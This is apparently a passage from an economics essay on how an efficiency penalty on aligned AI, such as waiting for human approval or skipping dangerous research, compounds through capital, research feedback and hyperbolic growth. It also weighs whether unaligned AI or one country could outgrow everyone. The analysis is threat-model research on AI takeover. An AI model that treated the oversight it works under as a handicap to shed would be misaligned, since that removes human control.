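Living standards diverge more slowly than capital in this model, because consumer goods still need the fixed factor. If the exponent on capital in the consumer sector is 1/3, consumption grows a third as fast as capital, at 3.3% a year for the rival and 2.8% for the aligned side. After a century with a penalty on A, the aligned side has 22% of its rival's capital but 61% of its consumption. Trammell and Korinek describe a version with labour as the fixed factor, in which machines multiply rapidly while workers still earn a constant share of the income from consumer goods. They set it aside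 because it relies on the Cobb–Douglas form, but it still suggests that household incomes can be a poor guide to which side is ahead.

Rebelo finds more generally that perpetual growth requires constant returns only in a "core" of capital goods, which must be made without any direct or indirect use of factors that cannot accumulate. Ruling out indirect use makes this condition hard to meet. For example, a factory where robots build robots does not qualify if its chips come from a plant that depends on human technicians.

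Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray worked out a similar condition for robots, which Trammell and Korinek summarise. Mookherjee and Ray named it after John von Neumann, who studied self-replicating machines. In the model, robot services are an input to making more robot services. Even with plentiful capital, growth continues only if each unit used this way yields more than one new unit. Otherwise human labour remains the bottleneck, and robots raise the ceiling on output only once. If an unaligned unit yields 1.05 new units and an aligned unit yields 10% fewer, or 0.945, only the unaligned side has a self-sustaining robot economy.

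Two penalties that reduce output equally today can therefore have very different effects later. A customer-service AI that turns down some requests lowers B, while an AI that designs chips or runs a foundry and waits for human approval at every step lowers A. A side that wanted to keep its share could accept heavy restrictions in consumer services and concentrate its alignment research on making AI efficient in the core. But the core is probably where people would least want to relax the restrictions, since a misaligned AI that controls the production of chips and robots could do the most harm.

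### When land or energy runs short

Constant returns cannot last forever on a finite planet. Solow remarked in a footnote that his theory could apply wherever farmers can keep clearing new land without the cost rising much. AK growth can likewise continue only while owners find new sites and energy at roughly constant cost. Trammell and Korinek treat endless exponential growth as physically impossible, and read the models as descriptions of a period before land, energy or some other limit binds. Once a limit binds, returns to capital diminish again.

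The penalty compounds only during that period, so the length of the period determines how far the aligned side falls behind. Let M be the factor by which the rival's capital grows before the limit binds. At growth rate g, this takes ln(M)/g years. Substituting this time into the formula for the ratio, and using sA = g + δ, gives

ratio at the end = M^(−τ(1 + δ/g))

In the running example, the exponent is −0.15, so a millionfold expansion leaves the aligned side with about 13% of its rival's capital. At 10% growth a year, that expansion takes 138 years.

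| Expansion of the rival's capital | Length of the phase | Aligned capital relative to rival's | Aligned share from an equal start | Aligned share from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 69 years | 0.35 | 26% | 97% |
| Millionfold | 138 years | 0.13 | 11% | 93% |
| Billionfold | 207 years | 0.04 | 4% | 82% |

For an expansion of a given size, faster growth reduces the damage. If A were 3, the rival would grow at 70% a year and finish a millionfold expansion in 20 years, and the aligned side would end with 0.23 of the rival's capital instead of 0.13. If A were 0.3, the same expansion would take 553 years, and the aligned side would end with 0.016 of the rival's capital. Slow growth is worse because both sides have to replace worn-out capital for longer, and the penalised side has less output to do it with. So a forecast of explosive growth is a reason to expect a larger loss only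 if the expansion also goes further.

Whether the aligned side recovers depends on who owns the scarce factor. If the two sides started with equal amounts of land and each has kept its own, the rival has far more machines per acre and earns less from each one. The aligned side then recovers much of the lost ground, as it would in the Solow model, and the penalty becomes a level effect again. But if the two sides have claimed land and energy in proportion to their capital, machines are equally crowded on both sides and the ratio does not recover from 0.13. Trammell expects that new technology may let large amounts of capital operate in international waters and outer space, where no country has jurisdiction. The side with more capital is likely to build there first and would presumably take the best sites.

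## Penalties on research, and growth that speeds up

In the examples so far, the two sides' technology either improves at the same rate or stays fixed, and the penalty affects only production. But new technology comes from research, and AI may come to do much of that research. An aligned AI that waits for approval before each experiment, or skips promising projects its owners consider too dangerous, discovers less than its rival. The two sides' technology then diverges, as does their output.

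### The research equation

Economists usually describe research with an equation of this form:

new technology in a year = c × R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the existing level of technology, R is the research input (the number of researchers, or of machines that do their work), and c is research productivity. The exponent λ is the percentage rise in discoveries when research input rises by 1%. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects new discoveries. It is positive if earlier inventions, such as the microscope, make later ones easier, and negative if the easy discoveries run out. Dividing by A gives

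growth of technology = c × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

Paul Romer's 1990 growth model corresponds to φ = 1. In that case A drops out of the right-hand side, so a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. Suppose the unaligned side's technology grows by 2% a year. A penalty that lowers c by 10% permanently reduces the aligned side's growth to 1.8%. After a century the aligned side has 82% of the unaligned side's technology, and after a thousand years it has 14%.

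Charles Jones's model of 1995, which he proposed after testing Romer's against post-war data, has φ below 1. Each further percentage gain in technology then takes more research than the last, so growth is steady only if research input itself keeps growing. If R grows at n a year, technology settles at a growth rate of λn/(1−φ), which does not depend on c. A research penalty therefore slows the aligned side only for a while. As it falls behind, its lower level of technology makes each percentage gain cheaper for it than for its rival, and the gap stops widening when the ratio of the two sides' technology reaches

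(1 − τ)^(1/(1−φ))

With a 10% penalty, the aligned side ends up with 95% of its rival's technology if φ is −1, 90% if φ is 0, 81% if φ is 0.5 and 35% if φ is 0.9.

In their 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones find the same dividing line for automation. In their model, machines take over some research tasks while people remain essential for the others. A one-off rise in automation raises only the level of technology if φ is below 1, but raises long-run growth if φ is 1.

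Jones's model adjusts slowly. If technology grows by 1.33% a year, as in the running example, half of the gap opens in 52 years when φ is 0 and in about 104 years when φ is 0.5, compared with 15 years for the capital gap in the Solow model. A research penalty could therefore look like a growth effect for several generations even if it was a level effect.

### When AI does the research

So far R has been a number that grows for reasons outside the model. If AI systems are the researchers, R depends on A. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* sets out the simplest version. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms allow more "AI researchers" to run on the same computers, and those researchers find still better algorithms. This is research feedback. Writing R as A × C, where C is the stock of computers, turns the equation into

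new technology in a year = c × C^λ × A^(λ+φ)

The exponent on existing technology is now λ + φ instead of φ, so the final ratio becomes

(1 − τ)^(1/(1−φ−λ))

If λ = 0.5 and φ = 0, a 10% research penalty eventually leaves the aligned side with 90% of its rival's technology without feedback, and 81% with it. If φ is 0.4 instead, the figures are 84% and 35%. Feedback widens the gap because the aligned side's worse algorithms let it run fewer effective researchers, so its algorithms improve less.

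These figures assume that the penalty removes 10% of discoveries. If an aligned AI instead thinks 10% more slowly, it supplies 10% less research input, which reduces discoveries by only about 5% when λ = 0.5. The final ratios are then 90% and 59%. When research is hard to do in parallel, losing some researchers matters less, but a runaway feedback loop is also less likely.

When λ + φ = 1, the gap no longer levels off. With a fixed stock of computers, technology grows at the constant rate c × C^λ. A 10% penalty permanently lowers that rate by 10%, so the gap compounds as it does in the AK model. If λ + φ is above 1, the growth rate rises with the level of technology.

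In principle, we can tell from past growth which side of the threshold research is on. Long-run growth in technology is λ/(1−φ) times growth in research input, so technology grows faster than its inputs exactly when λ + φ is above 1. Epoch AI describes this inference, but the inference extrapolates from human researchers. Epoch AI also warns that limits on parallel work could delay the explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating a similar condition, for a model that also includes economic feedback, as future work.

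A worked example in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) shows how quickly growth could accelerate above the threshold. In this example, the growth rate of software quality is proportional to quality raised to the power 0.39, which is λ + φ − 1 in the notation used here. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, the growth rate is more than ten times its starting value.

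With a 10% penalty in that example, the aligned side's first doubling takes 5 months instead of 4.5, and its ninth ends after about 19 months. The rival's doubling times add up to only 18.75 months, even with infinitely many doublings. In this calculation, the rival therefore has infinitely good software before the aligned side completes its ninth doubling. No real software improves without limit, so the calculation stops being realistic sometime before month 19, but the aligned side is already far behind by then.

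It is also unclear what software quality should measure. Some improvements let a developer run an AI of the same ability on fewer computers, which fits a model in which the number of researchers grows. Others let the developer train a more capable AI with the same computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* analyses the two separately and calls it frustrating to be uncertain how to weigh them against each other. A penalty may not be the same size for both. For example, a rule that requires human approval might slow routine experiments only a little, but slow an AI much more if humans struggle to assess its ideas.

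### How the capital loop and the research loop combine

The multipliers 1/(1−α) for capital and 1/(1−φ) for research are both sums of geometric series. In the Solow model, each round of lost capital is α times as large as the last. In Jones's model with a positive φ, lost technology slows discovery, and each round of loss is φ times as large as the last. Since output funds research and research raises output, a loss in one loop also starts a round of losses in the other.

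Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) illustrates how strong the combination can be. Imagine an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output a year. If investment over a generation doubles the first three, output doubles. If investment also doubles technology, output quadruples. In the next generation the economy has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. With every input tripled, output rises ninefold to 36. Growth speeds up only because the economy can also invest in technology.

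Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives the exact condition for a Cobb–Douglas economy with a constant population. Let β be the percentage rise in discoveries when capital rises by 1%. In the version where output is proportional to A, the loop gain is

1/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ)

When the loop gain is below 1, each trip around the loop, from technology to capital and back, adds less than the one before. At exactly 1 the economy grows steadily, and above 1 it accelerates towards infinite output at a finite date. The 2019 chapter stated the same condition, but its proof contained an error. Trammell found the error and gave a correct proof, and Jones's note contains a shorter one that he got from the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

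The loop gain also determines the long-run effect of an efficiency penalty. If the penalty falls only on production, the aligned side's final output relative to its rival's is

(1 − τ)^(1/((1−α)(1−loop gain)))

which reduces to the Solow result when capital contributes nothing to research. The table uses α = 1/3, φ = 0.5 and a 10% penalty.

| Capital's exponent in research (β) | Loop gain | Aligned output as % of rival's, penalty on production only | Penalty on production and research |
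|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85% | 62% |
| 1/6 | 0.5 | 73% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 21% | 0.9% |
| 1/3 | 1 | gap compounds | gap compounds |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | growth accelerates | growth accelerates |

Neither loop in the table is self-sustaining alone, since α and φ are both well below 1. Together they become self-sustaining once capital's exponent in research reaches a third. A penalty on production alone then compounds too, because lower output funds less research.

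Aghion and colleagues read α and β as the fractions of production tasks and research tasks that machines can do. If φ is 0.5, machines that do a third of each would then be enough for growth to explode. This result relies on the Cobb–Douglas form, which assumes that more of one task can make up fairly well for less of another. If research tasks are strong complements, Aghion and colleagues find that the tasks left to people hold back the rest, and growth explodes only once machines can do all the research tasks.

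*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines several research sectors that improve one another, so that better software speeds up research on other technologies and vice versa. Growth becomes explosive if the feedback between sectors and the feedback through research spending together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of other research produces a singularity, the paper's term for the mathematical blow-up, within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this if task automation advances fast enough.

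Much depends on that last condition. Jones and Chris Tonetti, whose work Princeton (2026) summarises, simulated an economy in which people still do some tasks and those tasks improve slowly. Explosive growth may still arrive, but these weak links delay it by about 75 years. Full automation of software research is also a demanding starting point, though 5% elsewhere is not.

Weak links matter even more if only one side has them. Suppose α and φ have the values in the table, the unaligned side's β is 0.4, and the aligned side's β is 0.3 because it keeps people in charge of more research. The loop gain is then 1.2 for the unaligned side and 0.9 for the aligned side, so the unaligned side's growth accelerates while the aligned side's does not, even if their AIs are equally productive at every task they both do.

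### Hyperbolic growth

Growth can accelerate without any research feedback. Aghion and colleagues add steady technical progress to an AK economy, so A rises every year and raises the growth rate. If A starts at 0.6 and improves by 2% a year, a 10% penalty on production lowers the aligned side's capital growth by 1.5 percentage points at first and by about 4 points after 50 years. By then it has 28% of its rival's capital, compared with 47% if A had stayed fixed. For a given amount of expansion, though, the aligned side falls less far behind when growth is faster. A billionfold expansion takes 72 years, instead of 207 with A fixed, and leaves the aligned side with 9% of its rival's capital instead of 4%.

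Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, because the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. The standard example is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate is proportional to output:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is starting output and k is the growth rate per unit of output. An economy that starts out growing at 5% a year grows at 10% once its output has doubled, and the formula gives infinite output after 20 years. An aligned side with the same starting output and a 10% penalty on k starts out growing at 4.5% a year, and the formula gives infinite output after 22.2 years.

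| Share of the way to the rival's blow-up date | Year | Rival's output, as a multiple of its start | Aligned output, as a multiple of its start | Aligned output as % of rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 91% |
| 90% | 18 | 10 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 100 | 9.2 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 19.98 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |

The gap grows slowly for most of the period, then widens almost all at once. On the rival's blow-up date, the aligned side's output is only ten times what it was at the start. For the same expansion by the rival, the aligned side also falls much further behind under hyperbolic growth than under constant returns. In the AK example, the aligned side still has half the rival's capital after the rival has grown a hundredfold, because an economy's growth rate there doesn't depend on its size. Under hyperbolic growth, the aligned side is slowed by both the penalty and its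 smaller size.

However, the aligned side reaches every level of output only 11% later than its rival. It has also grown a hundredfold by year 22, 2.2 years after the rival did. If growth stops at the same limit for both, the aligned side soon catches up. The penalty causes lasting harm if the rival can use those two years to do something irreversible.

The infinite value in the formula marks the point where the model stops applying. Roodman, who fitted a hyperbolic model to 12,000 years of world output, reads infinities as a sign that a model loses accuracy outside a certain range because a factor it omits has begun to matter. The best-known precedent he cites is from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and, evidently as a joke, gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the date population would become infinite. Population growth peaked at 2.1%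 a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, when Roodman was writing.

Roodman suggests that one missing factor is the time innovations take to spread, which makes growth happen in finite steps, so it never reaches infinity, though it may still become enormous. Another is natural resources. When he added resources that economic growth uses up, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed. The table therefore applies only to expansion that happens before such a limit. If the rival can grow tenfold before its growth stops accelerating, the relevant figure is 53%. The 9% figure applies only if it can grow a hundredfold first.

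### When starting size outweighs efficiency

Under the hyperbolic formula, growth depends on size, so a larger side can beat a more efficient one. The rival's growth rate is k times its output, and the aligned side's is 0.9k times its own. The aligned side therefore grows faster if its output is more than 1/0.9 times its rival's, so it must start with more than 1/1.9, or 52.6%, of the total. For a penalty of τ, the threshold is 1/(2 − τ).

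If the aligned side starts with 60%, its output blows up first. It has 83% of all output 90% of the way to that date, and almost 98% at 99% of the way. The rival's share shrinks toward zero, even though the rival is more efficient, because it started too small. If the aligned side starts with 51%, it loses despite being larger.

A larger share of output helps the aligned side less if growth accelerates more gently. If the growth rate rises with output raised to the power 0.39, as in the software example, the aligned side needs about 57% of output to stay ahead. With a power of 0.1, it needs 74%. In the AK model, the growth rate does not depend on size, so no starting share keeps the aligned side ahead indefinitely.

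This changes the reasoning behind strategy-stealing, in which Christiano's majority splits into 99 groups that each copy the AI. By splitting up, the majority loses its main advantage, its combined size. Suppose that the groups are separate closed economies, growth is hyperbolic and every group has a 10% penalty. When the AI's economy has grown a hundredfold, the humans' combined share has fallen from 99% to 90%. When it has grown a thousandfold, they hold slightly less than half. If the humans instead form one economy, they reach their blow-up date in about 1/89 of the time the AI takes to reach its own, and the penalty would have to exceed about 99% for the AI to outgrow them.

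### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson applied the argument from size to countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today countries grow roughly exponentially, so if two economies grow at the same rate and one is eight times larger, it stays eight times larger. After artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in his argument automates both mental and physical work, an economy could invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output. He thinks growth would then accelerate, and the largest economy would eventually produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative and notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

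A country that trades with others shares in their growth, so its growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a bloc of all the other countries would be three times as large and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to refuse trade and still outgrow the rest. Davidson finds it plausible that one could reach this share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together are already above half. A 10% penalty would raise the share an aligned bloc needs from 50% to 52.6%. This is a small change next to the shares above, but a bloc only just above half could lose its advantage.

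Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. The machines that print advanced chips, for example, come from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that cut itself off would have to reinvent them. Davidson replies that a break might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third without changing each country's share of the total. A leader might also separate gradually, or threaten to separate in order to negotiate trade that keeps it ahead. If output doubles every year or even every week, a few weeks of slower growth would be a small loss.

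The reply relies on both sides losing about the same share of their output. If an aligned bloc with 60% of output loses two-thirds of it and the rival loses only half of its 40%, each is left with 20% of the original total, and the 10% penalty then decides the contest in the rival's favour. So each side's dependence on the other's products matters at least as much as the efficiency of its AI.

Davidson also considers whether a majority would be willing to do this. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, and people who foresee this may prefer that nobody start. He thinks a shared ideology, or a government that can stop its own citizens from splitting off, could solve this problem. A human coalition against unaligned AI would have an unusually clear common purpose, but its members might still expect to compete with one another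 afterwards.

Davidson finds it less likely, though "strikingly plausible", that a single company could outgrow everyone. In his example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and doubles it every month for nine months. It ends with $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. If a penalty made the doublings 10% slower, the company would complete only 8.1 and end with about $274 trillion. Davidson would bet against such rapid doubling soon after AGI and has estimated a doubling time of about a year. He later added that such rapid doubling becomes more plausible if AI software improves explosively first.

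The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that the leader has to make each discovery itself, while others can often copy it cheaply, as Japan and China did during their rapid growth in the twentieth century. He argues that OpenAI made systems like its reasoning model o1 much easier to build just by announcing it with a graph of performance against computing time. Other countries can also train their AIs on the outputs of a model they can buy access to, and reverse-engineer chips and robots. He thinks the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

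Copying can turn a research penalty that compounds back into a level effect. Suppose, in Romer's case, that the rival's technology grows by 2% a year and the aligned side's own research delivers nine-tenths of that growth rate. If copying also closes 5% of the remaining gap each year, the aligned side's technology settles at 96% of its rival's. But if the rival's technology grows by 50% a year and copying is no faster, the aligned side's technology settles at only half of its rival's.

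Copying probably speeds up along with research if AI does it, but may not if people do. A laggard with its own capable AI can take a product apart and reproduce it much faster than human engineers, who may need two years to copy a machine that the leader replaces every month. Aghion and colleagues suggest that AI could make imitation almost instant, but that poorer countries may be unable to afford the machines, and that innovators who fear imitation may keep their discoveries secret instead of patenting them. An aligned side may also refuse to copy discoveries that its rules forbid, and those may be the ones that gave its rival an advantage.

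Davidson expects that without such secrecy the leader's AI would spread, because much of what it needs is in other countries. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad, for example by helping German factories build robots. Those robots, and the robots they build, would then be in Germany. If the leader reached the limits of technology and stopped growing, other countries would catch up, unless the leader had already used its lead to claim the resources of the solar system.

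But a country's output can grow while foreigners own more and more of it. Davidson raises the possibility that American companies could use their profits to buy most of the world's physical capital. The German government could still tax factories in Germany, but the after-tax income would go to their American owners.

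## When both sides own capital in one market

If Americans owned many of the factories in Germany, comparing the two countries' output would not show whose wealth was growing faster. Aligned and unaligned AI could share one economy in the same way, selling to the same customers and hiring from the same workforce.

Suppose aligned and unaligned AI run on different machines in one economy, where capital has diminishing returns. An unaligned machine earns the market return, r, which is its yearly earnings before depreciation as a fraction of its price. An aligned machine does nine-tenths as much work, so it earns 0.9r. Suppose also that each side invests only in its own machines, since an aligned owner who could invest in the other side's would escape the penalty.

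In a single market, each side's investment also affects the other side's income. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel give the example of a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs another oasis earns more, but the price of water falls, so the other owners earn less and buyers gain. Similarly, when the unaligned side builds more machines, the return on aligned machines also falls, but wages rise for workers on both sides.

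### Wages as an anchor

In *Distribution of Income and Wealth Among Individuals* (1969), Joseph Stiglitz found that families in a Solow economy end up equally rich, however unequal they were at first, if they earn the same wage, save the same fraction of their income and divide their estates equally. Savings from wages add the same amount to every family's wealth each year, which is a proportionally larger gain for a poor family than for a rich one.

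The same mechanism limits the harm from an efficiency penalty. In the running example, with α = 1/3, a typical family in the steady state has capital of 357 and income of 100, of which 67 is wages and 33 is the return on its capital (r is 9.3%). An aligned family with the same capital earns 67 in wages but only 30 on its capital, so it saves 24.2. It needs to save 25 to replace worn-out machines and keep up with 2% growth, so its capital falls behind the typical family's. Once its capital is 5% lower, at 340, it needs to save 23.8, which is what it saves, so the gap stops growing.

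In general, the aligned side's capital per person, K_a, stops falling behind when

s × (wage + (1 − τ) × r × K_a) = (g + δ) × K_a

If the aligned side is too small to affect market prices, r is α(g + δ)/s and wages are a fraction 1 − α of average income. Its wealth per person, relative to the rival's, then settles at

(1 − α)/(1 − α + ατ)

The ratio of incomes settles at the same value. The table compares this with two closed economies, for a 10% penalty. In the last two columns, the aligned side has 99% of the population, so it does affect prices.

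| Capital exponent α | Aligned wealth per person as % of rival's, closed economies | Same, one market | Half-life of the adjustment, one market | Aligned share of wealth with 99% of the people, closed economies | Same, one market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 85% | 95% | 14 years | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 53% | 52 years | 97% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.003% | 9% | 91 years | 0.3% | 10% |

A small aligned side does much better in a common market than in a closed economy, where the penalty lowers its workers' wages as well as its profits. In a common market, its workers earn the same wages as everyone else, partly by operating the rival's machines.

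An aligned majority may do worse in a common market than behind closed borders, as it does when α is 0.9. Behind closed borders, the unaligned 1% of the population would have to operate all the unaligned machines, which limits how many are worth building. In a common market, the 1% can hire the other 99%. Each unaligned person ends up with about ten times the wealth of each aligned person, and the 1% holds about a tenth of all wealth. Open borders therefore protect the majority's wages but remove the main obstacle to a small rival's expansion.

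Stiglitz's later *New Theoretical Perspectives on the Distribution of Income and Wealth among Individuals* distinguishes centrifugal forces, which spread fortunes apart, from centripetal forces, which pull them together. A difference in returns is centrifugal, and saving from wages is centripetal. Saving from wages prevails here only because its effect grows stronger the further a family falls behind, while the penalty takes the same percentage from rich and poor.

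Like wages, land rent can limit how far the aligned side falls behind, but less reliably. Trammell estimates that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income. If rent of that size were the only income besides the return on capital, and both sides owned equal amounts of land per person, the aligned side would end up with 34% of the rival's wealth per person. But people can sell land, and often have. Trammell cites Piketty's figure that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

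A wage also protects only people who have one. Edhan and Hellman find that, close to full automation, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs still need a person, even while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. People who lost their jobs would lose the anchor. AI workers could not replace it, because owners can invest to get more of them, as with any other capital.

### Owners who live on capital income alone

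Now suppose the owners on both sides have no wages or land. The rival's capital grows at sr − δ and the aligned side's at s(1 − τ)r − δ, so the ratio of their wealth falls every year by

s × τ × r

Diminishing returns do not stop the ratio from falling. They lower r while the economy accumulates capital, but r stops falling at the steady state, and the aligned side still earns less than its rival on every machine. With the running example's saving rate, r settles at 9.3% if α is 1/3. The ratio then falls by 0.23% a year and halves in about 300 years. As α approaches 1, r approaches 28% and the ratio halves in about 99 years.

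The figure of 300 years assumes that owners save only a quarter of what their machines earn. At a 9.3% return, that saving doesn't cover depreciation, so both sides' fortunes shrink by more than 2% a year while workers who save a quarter of their wages gradually acquire the capital. To keep a constant share of the economy's capital, the rival has to save 75% of its gross return, more than half of which replaces worn-out machines. If the aligned side also saves 75%, the ratio falls by 0.7% a year and halves in 99 years, whatever α is. So the 99-year figure is the relevant one for owners rich enough to matter in the long run.

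If an aligned side starts with 99% of the capital and its workers save nothing, its share would fall to half after about 600 years. Faster growth would shorten this time considerably. Once the rival owns most of the capital, the ratio falls by τ(g + δ) a year. With trend growth of 27% a year, as in the automated economy with scarce land described earlier, the ratio would then halve in about 22 years.

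Economic statistics would show very little of this. Output would grow at its steady trend, and the ratio of capital to output would hardly change. An economist could correctly conclude that the economy has diminishing returns but wrongly infer from this that the penalty causes a one-time loss. Solow's model supports that inference only if each side owns a fixed factor.

### Owners who choose how much to save

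So far we have assumed that both sides save a fixed fraction of their income, whatever return they earn. But people who earn a low return may decide saving is not worth it, and then even a wage doesn't keep them invested.

Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that the most patient people would come to own everything. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for an economy where households discount the future at different rates and cannot borrow. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. Later work showed that Becker's economy may cycle instead of settling down, but Ramsey's conjecture holds in the same model in continuous time.

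A lower return has the same effect as greater impatience. Suppose the economy grows at 2% a year and owners let their consumption grow at the net return minus their rate of impatience. If the rival's rate of impatience is 3%, it invests until the net return has fallen to 5%, which is a gross return of 10% with 5% depreciation. An equally patient aligned owner earns 9% gross and 4% net, so its consumption grows by only 1% a year, as it would for an owner with no penalty and a 4% rate of impatience. Eventually the aligned owner has consumed all its capital and lives on its wages, which are two-thirds of average income if α is 1/3 but only 1% if α is 0.99.

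An aligned owner can offset the penalty by being more patient. If its rate of impatience is 2% instead of 3%, the two sides keep pace, and at 1.9% the aligned side would eventually own everything despite its penalty. This all-or-nothing outcome exaggerates the practical importance of small differences, because a gap of 0.1 points a year takes about 700 years to halve the loser's relative wealth. Since the owner with the highest return after subtracting impatience eventually owns everything, the dispute between Christiano and Dai over human saving and the question of the efficiency penalty are parts of the same calculation. An unaligned AI might have the advantage in both return and patience.

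Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, add automation to this setting. Their workers and capitalists differ only in that workers are worse at holding capital and lose more of it each year to costs. Bond and Kremens call this difference "mathematically isomorphic" to a difference in patience. It also describes an efficiency penalty well, so the workers can represent the aligned side. In their model, machines learn to do a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, and tasks are strong complements.

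The speed of automation determines whether the worse investors fall behind permanently. Below a threshold speed, they hold no capital in the long run, but their consumption grows as fast as the capitalists' because the tasks left to people become increasingly valuable. Above it, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero and the two groups' consumption diverges permanently, although workers still become richer and work less.

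For example, suppose a unit of capital produces 0.2 units of output a year once all tasks are automated, capital depreciates at 5% a year, and people discount the future at 3% a year. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 between tasks and 0.6 between consumption and leisure. The threshold is then 6% of the remaining tasks a year. If machines learn 4% of the remaining tasks a year, both sides' consumption grows by 4.8% a year, although wages settle at about 11% of output. If machines learn 10% a year and the aligned side has a 10% penalty, consumption grows by 7.2% a year for the unaligned side and 6.0% for the aligned side. The aligned side's consumption relative to the unaligned side's halves every 58 years.

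Bond and Kremens estimate, in a rough calibration, that current automation in the United States is below the threshold. The calibration dates from November 2024 and relies partly on a forecast of how much AI would automate over ten years, so it is a better guide to the economy before recent AI than to a fully automated one.

They also compare two ways a government could ensure that workers receive 20% of income. In the example, consumption grows by 4.8% a year if the government taxes capital and pays everyone a basic income, but by only 2.9% if it slows automation until wages make up 20% of income. Like wages, a basic income would give the aligned side income that the penalty does not reduce, but only for as long as someone could tax the rival.

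### Who would own a fully automated economy

Trammell and Patel's essay extends the argument to an economy in which machines can replace all labour, so wages no longer narrow gaps in wealth. If everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction and earned the same return, income inequality would stabilise. They suggest it would do so at a Gini coefficient of 0.95, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person receives all income. The highest on record for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But if some people persistently save a larger fraction or earn a higher return, inequality keeps growing.

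Trammell and Patel expect the rich to do both. Many of the best investments are in young private companies, which are open mainly to large investors, and private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. This advantage comes from size, so it might help an aligned majority that pooled its money. But an efficiency penalty lowers returns for owners of any size.

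They conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to some of the people who were richest when automation arrived, or to their heirs. These would be the ones who save the most, can bind themselves and their heirs to keep saving, and take the right amount of risk, which is roughly the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth (the Kelly rule).

The amount of risk an owner takes affects how fast their wealth grows. Suppose an investment gains 50% or loses 30% each year with equal probability. An owner who puts everything into it has a typical growth rate of 2.4% a year. An owner who follows the Kelly strategy, which here means always keeping a third of their wealth in cash, grows at 3.2%, the maximum. One who keeps two-thirds in cash also grows at 2.4%. After a century, the first and third owners typically have about 45% of the Kelly investor's wealth. An aligned AI whose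 owners insist on that much caution could therefore lose ground about as fast as one with a 10% penalty, even if it did every task as well as its rival.

Humans would start with one of these advantages, since they own almost everything now. Unaligned AIs might have the others. Trammell and Patel remark that AIs may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy. In a human family, any one heir can squander the fortune.

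thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that the conclusion follows from the essay's premises, and attacks the premises, especially the unstated one that humans remain the main owners of capital. He argues that the highest returns would go to AIs instructed to seek them, so if AIs could own property they would end up with all of it. Jan Kulveit, a critic he quotes with approval, makes a more specific objection in a comment on the essay. Rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and AIs will know better than humans which kinds to buy. This amounts to an efficiency penalty on human investors, and it might persist even if aligned AI were as productive as any other, unless the humans let their own AI choose their investments.

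Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a progressive global tax on capital. They also suggest a minimum spending rate, which would stop the thriftiest from outgrowing everyone else. Christiano had likewise suggested that a majority could tax savers. The majority would have to act early, though. Trammell and Patel estimate that when capital returns 5% a year, an investor who makes all new investments outside a high-tax country needs around a decade to have twice as much capital abroad as at home. At a 100% return, it takes one year. A country that attracted enough of this capital might soon outgrow the countries trying to impose the tax.

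### Owners who never tire of accumulating

In June 2026, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel argued to his guests that firms or AIs that reinvest everything will grow faster than those that spend on human services. Eventually, what the reinvestors want will determine what the economy produces. He thought this required no new kind of creature, since Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend them, but instead has it build data centres.

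In Trammell's more careful version of the argument, two people may differ in whether they want a human therapist without that alone affecting who becomes richer. But if one of them never runs out of uses for capital, perhaps because they want to explore the universe, that person will save more and eventually own most of the wealth.

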